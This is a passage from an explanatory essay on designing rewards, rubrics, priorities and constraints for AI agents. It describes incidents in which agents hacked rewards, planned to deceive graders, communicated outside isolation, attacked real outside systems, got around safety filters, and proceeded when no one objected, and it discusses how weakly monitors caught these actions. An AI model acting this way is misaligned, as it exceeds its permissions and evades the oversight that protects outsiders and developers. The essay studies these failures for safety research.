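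Financial analysts raised a similar objection when *FinAutoRubric* (2026) asked them to compare machine-written rubrics with experts' rubrics. On five questions, one analyst preferred the expert's rubric because the machine's "put too much weight on inputs and intermediate calculations". On another question, an answer containing only some looked-up revenue figures would have earned 12.4 points under the machine's rubric and none under the expert's.

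*PRBench* tells writers not to repeat a criterion. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), in which models playing different roles each write criteria, removes only exact duplicates, on the grounds that a point several roles raise independently may be important. Such agreement is reasonable evidence for a larger weight, but a designer can raise the weight directly. Keeping reworded duplicates brings back the splitting bias, because the weight then depends on how many roles happened to phrase the point differently.

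*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) reduces the weight of criteria that tend to be met together. This catches duplicates that differ in wording, but it can also penalize separate objectives that happen to correlate. For example, accurate answers may usually be clear as well, but people can still want each quality for its own sake.

### Whether the points add up

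In *PRBench*, an answer that misses a critical criterion is supposed to fail, but four extras at 3 points each outweigh a critical criterion at 10. Four optional criteria also outweigh an essential one under Gunjal and colleagues' weights. The papers' descriptions of their criteria therefore fail the analysts' test for a weighted sum, because no number of extras should make up for a missing essential.

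An agent will make such a trade if it is easy. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) describes a reward that added correctness to four measures of good conduct, such as basing answers on retrieved evidence and avoiding redundant steps. The agent earned the conduct points whether or not its answer was correct, and they were often easier to get than the correctness points. *GDPO* (2026) reports that models often pursue the easiest reward regardless of its weight. In its experiments, withholding the easier reward until the harder one passed a threshold gave better results on the highest-priority objective than increasing the harder reward's weight.

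If the weights had been true exchange rates, taking the easy points first would have been the right behaviour. The developers wanted a priority, which a weight can't express. Researchers have tried several formulas that can:

- *V-Rubrics* (2026) cancels the credit for an answer if the grader confirms a listed pitfall.
- *ClinConsensus* gives nothing to an answer that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria, though the ten need not include the vital ones.
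- Safe RLHF, as *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, treats safety as a limit on the pursuit of helpfulness.
- *Right in the Right Way* (2026) multiplies a correctness check by a score from a model that compares solutions with human ones. On number puzzles, cheating solutions still earned points when the two were added, but multiplying took their reward to zero once the model spotted the cheating. On bug fixing, the choice made little difference.

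A veto is also a value judgment, because it means that no number of merits can make up for a particular fault. A designer should ask people whether they agree with that before using a veto.

In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) drop the points assigned to each criterion. They treat the criteria like exam questions that all test one underlying quality, and estimate that quality from the pattern of passes and failures. A model trained this way scored 1.7 points higher on the criteria than one trained with the standard method, averaged over four sets of questions. The approach suits a rubric that measures one thing. If the criteria stand for competing objectives, how well a criterion separates good answers from bad ones doesn't measure how much anyone cares about it.

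### Changing the weights, the criteria or the grader

In the medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, changing the weights didn't help, but adding a missing criterion did. Gunjal and colleagues trained models on variants of a rubric and tested them on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, and their results suggest the same.

| Rubric used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Essential criteria only | 34.9% |
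| All criteria | 37.2% |
| All criteria, without importance labels | 38.8% |
| All criteria except pitfalls | 37.2% |

Using more criteria raised the score, and removing the importance labels did not lower it. The pitfalls made no difference either. The researchers suspect that the language model wrote them poorly because it is hard to predict how another model will go wrong.

*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from new weights. It uses Saaty's analytic hierarchy process, with a language model instead of a manager comparing the criteria. The model compares two criteria at a time, in both orders, and picks the more important one. The method assigns the same fixed ratio to every such preference and has the model review its answers if the consistency ratio is too high.

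With a ratio of 2, three criteria in a clear order always get weights of 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20, however much they differ in importance. Yet these weights matched people's preferences between answers more often than equal weights did on all six benchmarks, by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues chose the ratio separately for each benchmark, but on average every ratio they tried from 2 upwards beat the best competing method.

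They then trained three small models on the resulting rewards. Before training, the smallest had a length-corrected win rate of 16.7% on a standard test. Training raised this to 19.1% with equal weights and 23.5% with the new weights. The weights may have mattered here because Yang and colleagues began with equal weights on lists that mixed essentials with headings and friendly closings, which left a lot to correct. None of these experiments used weights from a careful interview with people, so they don't show how much elicitation would add.

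A better grader fixes a different problem. Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same model once with a weak grader and once with a strong one, then had three much stronger models check the results. They counted the criteria that the grader had just begun to mark as met but all three checkers rejected. The checkers also rated overall quality from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
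|---|---|---|
| New credits rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21% |
| New credits rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19% to 28% |
| Change in overall quality, medicine | −2.26 | −0.95 |
| Change in overall quality, science | −1.65 | −0.31 |

The strong grader prevented most of the false credit and more than half of the damage. But the rubric's omissions remained, and the trained model's answers were still worse than the original model's. Each setting had only one training run, although the weak grader's failure also appeared with two larger models.

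Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes. In about a third of cases, the criterion required several things and the grader accepted only some of them. Writers can prevent this by putting one requirement in each criterion, as *PRBench* calls for. But splitting a criterion in two doubles its weight unless the writer divides the points.

The results also depend on the choice of test. On HealthBench, the model trained with the strong grader kept improving until the end of training. HealthBench puts 76.1% of its weight on whether a response includes particular content, so it may reward the same padding that the checkers disliked.

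Other researchers are trying to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the model cannot tailor its answers to a fixed list. The criteria's relative weights stay about the same on average, and the method can't supply a missing objective. *RubricArmor* (2026) checks a rubric for defects and repairs them before training. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a grader to see when a model starts to exploit them.

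### Teaching people how to answer

Reward models also depend on an assumption about what people are judging. Suppose a vehicle on a grid loses a point per move, gains one for each coin and gets 50 for reaching its goal. One short clip shows it taking a detour to collect coins. Another shows it heading straight for the goal, but the clip ends before it arrives. The first clip has the higher *partial return*, the total reward within the clip. The second has lower *regret*, meaning its decisions are closer to the best possible ones. Most training methods assume that people choose by partial return. If people choose by regret instead, these methods learn the wrong reward.

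Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), tested whether people can be influenced to choose more in line with an assumed preference model. They taught every participant the vehicle's true reward, then asked them to choose between clips, typically 50 pairs each. Some groups got help that favoured partial return, others got help that favoured regret, and control groups got neither.

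| Help given | People per group | Closer to partial return? | Closer to regret? | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each clip's partial return or regret on screen | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Lessons in calculating it | 10 | Yes | Yes | Regret only |
| The same lessons, then a new task | 10 | Yes | No | Both |
| A reworded question | 9 | Slightly | Not significantly | Both |

The first kind of help is impossible in practice because it requires already knowing the reward. The last takes almost no effort because it only changes the wording of the question. The researchers asked the control group "Which path do you prefer?" and the other groups either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a version of the game with random teleportation, rewording did not significantly move people towards the intended model, and one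 question significantly moved them towards a different model. The groups were small, and the researchers judged the learned rewards by comparing graphs, without a statistical test.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change how people express preferences without changing the underlying reward. The best argument for this is that "Which do you prefer?" is ambiguous. If a robot squeezes past a pedestrian and happens to frighten nobody, one person may judge the outcome and another the decision. The algorithm treats both answers the same way, so telling people which to judge prevents a misunderstanding. Decision analysts do much the same when they teach managers to compare whole swings with everything else held fixed. Untrained answers are not free of influence either, since earlier studies cited in the paper found that people change their judgments when they know they are training an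 AI.

But the experiment could not test whether instruction distorts what people want, because the researchers had told the participants what to want. The delivery robot's managers have their own preferences, and some may not fit a weighted sum. For example, they might mind a near miss more on a trip that is already late. If an analyst trains them to judge near misses and minutes separately, their answers will fit a weighted sum better, but the reward will leave out something they care about. The better fit would then look like evidence that a weighted sum describes their preferences.

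Instructions can therefore legitimately explain what a question refers to, such as the outcome or the decision, but they distort the answers if they tell people how much something should matter or whether two things interact. Because the difference can be hard to see in practice, an analyst can test for additivity before any training, then afterwards show the managers pairs of whole trips ranked by the learned reward and ask, without instructions, whether they agree.

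It may also be better to choose a preference model that fits how people already answer than to train people to fit a model. When participants moved to a new task, the control group's answers fitted the regret model better than the trained group's answers fitted the partial return model. A designer who assumes regret would need to train people less, though regret is harder to compute when learning a reward.

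## Agents whose tasks and options cannot be listed in advance

The delivery robot has one job, so an analyst could ask its managers about that job before training began. A general agent takes instructions in ordinary language. It might check expense claims in the morning and repair software in the afternoon, with access to email, a company card and the internet. Its developers can still interview people about weights, but that method depends on listing the agent's tasks and options in advance, which is no longer possible.

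### Assumptions that fail

An interview needs a fixed decision, because a weight compares changes that particular options would bring. Suppose the robot company tells an office agent to find out why deliveries in the north of the city are late. When the managers weight speed against accuracy, they imagine the agent choosing between ways to analyse the trip records. They don't consider that the records might be missing, in which case the agent would have to choose between reporting that it can't answer, making up an explanation, and logging in to a supplier's system with a password it has found.

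Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, attributes the break-in partly to the test. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks cannot be solved in the way the instructions required. An agent given one of those tasks had to choose between failing honestly and finding a way to cheat.

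The list of attributes has no natural end either. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of AI systems that surprised the researchers who built them. Some systems exploited a reward that left something out. Others broke constraints that their developers had never stated because they thought breaking them was impossible, so no interview would have elicited them. In one of the paper's illustrations, a robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter hides things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. The cases were chosen for being surprising, so they cannot show how often such behavior occurs. Some of the surprises were welcome, such as a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like an operator's mistake and helped win the game, and a designer who penalized everything unfamiliar would lose those too.

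Some attributes also have no fixed measure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that judging whether an action is helpful means working out what the other person is trying to do. Helpfulness therefore has to be measured differently for each request, whereas a near miss is the same kind of event on every trip.

Ranges are just as hard to fix. Suppose the managers say that saving an hour is worth sending unwanted emails to four outsiders, so each outsider affected counts as 15 lost minutes. If the attribute is "outsiders affected", the agent will also publish one outsider's home address to save 16 minutes. The analyst could widen the range to include a data leak that affects a million people. Even at 15 minutes per person, avoiding the leak is worth 250,000 hours, so if it gets 100 points in swing weighting, saving an hour should get 0.0004. But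 most people in Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's experiment answered in multiples of ten.

People also need to be able to picture the outcomes they compare. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Some risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn how the scoring worked. An analyst would be unlikely to think of asking about this beforehand, and it was hard to picture even afterwards. METR's investigators had so many long transcripts that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. If people rank behaviour using summaries like these, their rankings will partly reflect how the summaries describe it.

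### Goals that differ from the reward

Even a perfect reward helps only if training produces an agent that pursues it. Suppose every customer in the delivery robot's training area has a green parcel box. A robot that learned to go to customers and one that learned to go to green boxes would earn the same reward, so training could produce either. In a new district where other people also have green boxes, the second robot would deliver parcels to strangers. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*. Changing the weights on near misses and minutes would not prevent it, because both robots would earn the same reward in training under any weights.

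The OpenAI agents worked out early how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, and METR's understanding is that submitting those answers would have succeeded. But the agents expected a grader to read the record of their work and disqualify them. So instead of simply pursuing their score as written, they spent days looking for ways to deceive a check that OpenAI had never implemented. The agents that risked their own tasks for the group are harder to interpret. Some thought they were already disqualified and had little to lose, and one researcher noted that training had rewarded cooperation between agents in some cases.

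Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Anthropic trained a variant of its model Claude Opus 4.8 to be more willing to exploit flaws in its rewards. In a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, this variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models tested did so in any run. The habit of cheating on training tasks apparently carried over to a situation with much higher stakes. The simulation made the attack technically easy in order to test willingness, so the percentage does not predict how often a real attack would occur.

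### Whether better weights would have prevented the incidents

Anthropic's assessment mainly concerns four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. None of the instructions specified which systems the models were allowed to attack. To find out what might have stopped the models, Anthropic reran parts of three incidents, sometimes after changing the evidence the model saw.

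| Agents | How they described the target | Effect of a clearer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | Signs that the attack was unauthorized made it much less likely |
| An internal Anthropic model | Part of a complete copy of the internet | It stopped on realizing its mistake, but continued in most reruns |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulation | Only unambiguous evidence that the target was real made it stop |
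| OpenAI's agents | Outside their assigned task | Their instructions already ruled the attack out, and most of those on the message board joined in |

A fuller list of objectives would probably have helped with Opus 4.7, because the list lacked permission, and the model responded to information about permission. It would have helped less with Mythos 5. The OpenAI agents already had the relevant rule and recognized that the attack was unethical. The scoring left the rule out, but adding a check for it might not have helped, because the agents already expected a check and tried to falsify their records in response.

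Better weights would have helped little, though Anthropic did face one choice that looks like a weighting problem, between two versions of Mythos 5. The first was trained on some tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, where it could earn reward only by accepting failure. The second was trained without those tasks and with a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and Anthropic released it.

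The company now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake. But a careful interview about the value of usability and alignment would probably have led to the same choice, because the tests measured alignment poorly and showed almost no loss to weigh against the gain in usability.

Changing the training reward seems to help. Anthropic took a partly trained copy of Mythos 5 and continued its training with a broader set of these alignment tasks. Another model then scored how far each version distorted evidence to justify its actions, from 1 (best) to 10. The copy's average fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, while the released model's was 4.1. We could call this adding an objective, because the reward now favours giving up when the rules leave no way to succeed. But the agent learned this behaviour from many situations, and a line in its instructions might not have had the same effect.

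The simplest remedies change the test setup rather than the agents' objectives. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test systems had been isolated from the internet, as intended. OpenAI's agents would have had less incentive to cheat if all their tasks had been possible.

### Strict priorities

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page draft is meant to guide the company's models from 2027. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

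In its strictest form, a priority ordering compares two options on the most important objective and considers the next objective only if they tie. It needs no ranges or exchange rates, so it can still rank options that nobody foresaw. The rule about failing tasks also fits the 2026 incidents well, because impossible tasks contributed to several of them. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and the OpenAI agents show that an agent can recognize a rule without following it.

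Keeney objects that a strict ordering implies an unlimited trade-off. Suppose the delivery robot puts safety first. One route takes 20 minutes with an average of 0.100 near misses, and another takes 40 minutes with 0.099. The robot must take the slower route, which means treating one near miss as equivalent to at least 20,000 minutes of delay, compared with the managers' 6.7 minutes. It would have to take that route even if it took a week. Because a robot that stays in the depot causes no near misses, it would never make a delivery.

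The reply is that some limits are meant to hold no matter how much reward the agent could gain by breaking them. The managers would not let the robot disable its stop button for any number of punctual deliveries, so asking them to name a number would misrepresent their view. A large finite weight would also misrepresent it, because an agent that could earn enough reward elsewhere would eventually disable the button despite the penalty.

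Each argument is right about a different objective. Obeying the stop button is usually a yes-or-no matter, so most of the robot's options tie on it and lower priorities can determine the choice. Near misses are a matter of degree, so options rarely tie exactly and speed would almost never affect the choice.

Uncertainty can force trade-offs even when objectives are strictly ordered. A routine software update might have a one-in-a-billion chance of making the stop button fail, and an ordering that puts the stop button first would forbid the update if leaving the software alone were even slightly safer. The designer then has to decide which risks are small enough to ignore, which is the kind of trade-off the ordering was supposed to avoid. An absolute limit makes more sense when it applies to what the agent deliberately does than when it applies to every small change in risk.

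### Hard constraints

A hard constraint prohibits certain acts and leaves the agent to choose among the rest by some other method, such as a weighted sum. Microsoft's draft also contains hard constraints, since it bans certain actions, according to *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026). A robot that must never disable its stop button can still deliver parcels. If it instead had to minimize the number of disabled stop buttons in the city, it might spend all day guarding other robots.

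Constraints are easy to state and check, and they don't require anyone to assign a weight to unthinkable outcomes. But someone has to write them beforehand, in words that an agent can reinterpret. In Anthropic's tests, one form of biased reasoning was redefining a prohibited act so that it no longer seemed prohibited. Looking for loopholes accounted for 12.7% of the training episodes in which a classifier flagged Mythos 5 for biased reasoning.

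Software outside the agent can enforce a constraint whatever the agent's goals are. Anthropic checked how a filter it uses in one of its products would have handled the actions in three of the incidents. The filter would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's, perhaps because that model's attack looked like an ordinary exercise. Mythos 5 often tried to get around the blocks.

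A separate monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not. The monitor had also accepted the model's claims about a simulation. An enforcer that has to interpret a rule can therefore make the same mistake as the agent, especially if it reads the agent's reasoning before judging.

### Written principles and judgment

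Some developers publish a *constitution* for their models, a document that describes in ordinary language how a model should behave. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, calls the company's draft a constitution of sorts in Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). A constitution can contain priorities and bans, but it relies heavily on principles such as honesty and care for others, which the model must use judgment to apply. Unlike a rubric, it doesn't need a separate list of criteria for each task.

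The main advantage of a principle is that it covers cases nobody has listed. A principle against harming outsiders, for example, applies to a leaked address, a blocked pavement and an attack on another company. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models may already approximate the meaning of many such concepts, because they have learned from human text how people use the words. They also warn that these models are still limited in reasoning with concepts that combine several parts.

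A model can understand a principle and still fail to apply it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical, then found reasons to take part in it in a simulated business. Mythos 5 went wrong in a similar way. Fresh copies of the model that saw individual pieces of evidence from its incident, without the task history, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The model could evidently interpret the evidence, but it did so less well when the honest conclusion would have meant stopping.

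Principles also leave the exchange rates between objectives unstated, so two models trained on the same principle could learn different rates. Developers can look for such differences by asking each model to choose between pairs of whole outcomes, as an auditor does with a reward function. The choices will reveal a model's rates only in situations the developers think to test, and only if the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested.

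### Values without a common scale

None of these methods settles what an agent should do when two important values conflict and neither has priority. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that sometimes there is no correct exchange rate between the values. In their example, a person can stay in a democratic country and face a severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to one that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may neither prefer one option nor consider the two equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a *preferential gap*.

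A small bonus can help distinguish a gap in someone's preferences from a tie. Suppose someone can't choose between emigrating and staying. If they regarded the two options as exactly equal, an extra $100 for emigrating would lead them to emigrate. If they still can't choose, they don't regard the options as equal. A utility function can't represent this, because it always gives one option a higher number or both the same number.

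The standard argument against having such gaps in preferences is that they let others exploit you. Suppose the person would rather emigrate with $100 than without it, but has no preference between either of these and staying. They might swap emigrating with the $100 for staying, then swap staying for emigrating without it, and end up $100 worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work showing that an agent with such gaps can avoid this kind of exploitation by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down.

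A decision analyst would answer that the person still has to stay or go, and that either choice puts freedom and security on a common scale for that decision. Refusing to state the trade-off makes it harder to examine. Many trade-offs also seem impossible at first because they are unfamiliar, but become manageable once an analyst describes specific amounts. If some uncertainty remains, Troffaes and Sahlin's limits on weights can represent it.

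Accepting this last reply means conceding a good deal, because options that rank differently under different allowed weights are in effect separated by a preferential gap. The remaining disagreement is about whether further questions should close that gap. For near misses and minutes they usually should, since a robot needs some rate to drive by and nobody's identity depends on the exact figure. With emigration, an analyst who keeps asking may be creating a preference instead of finding one. Having to choose once also doesn't commit a person to a rate that an agent could apply to other choices, let alone to other people.

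The difference matters more for an agent than for a single decision maker. If developers build one exchange rate between freedom and security into a model that advises millions of people, the model may steer them all the same way before they have made up their own minds. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore suggest modelling decisions in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by each value separately, then puts the values on a common scale where possible, and finally decides. An agent built this way could tell the person when values have no common scale and leave the choice to them.

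### Asking again during the task

An agent that can ask questions during a task avoids several problems of a single interview beforehand. When it asks, the decision is specific, the options are known, and the person has fewer hypothetical outcomes to imagine. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result on updating an incomplete reward supports this in principle, provided the agent doesn't change the world too fast between updates. In practice, though, Opus 4.7 almost never questioned its assumption that the real company was part of the exercise, even though one message to the people running the test could have corrected it.

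The obvious drawback of asking is that it takes people's time. Suppose a question takes a manager five minutes, and acting on a wrong assumption would take 1,000 hours to put right. If the answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask whenever the chance of being wrong is above one in 12,000. This calculation needs only a rough exchange rate between the manager's time and the repair time, because the two amounts are so far apart. For a mistake that would take ten minutes to fix, the threshold is one in two, and an agent that asked when the chance was lower would be a nuisance. A penalty for unnecessary questions, like the one in Mythos 5's training, is therefore reasonable if unnecessary questions can be identified during training. Anthropic doesn't single out that penalty as a cause of the incidents.

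The calculation also relies on the agent's own estimate of the chance that it is wrong, and biased reasoning distorts that estimate. An agent that has convinced itself that everything around it is simulated will see no reason to ask. Developers can require approval for certain kinds of action, however confident the agent is, but then they have to list those kinds in advance.

Someone with the right authority also has to be there to answer. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and no people took part. The OpenAI agents consulted one another, following elaborate conventions about who could hold or veto a plan. METR describes one agent that announced a risky step and said it would go ahead unless another agent objected. It waited about 40 seconds, received no reply and proceeded. Asking protects people only if the agent needs approval from one of them and treats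 silence as refusal.
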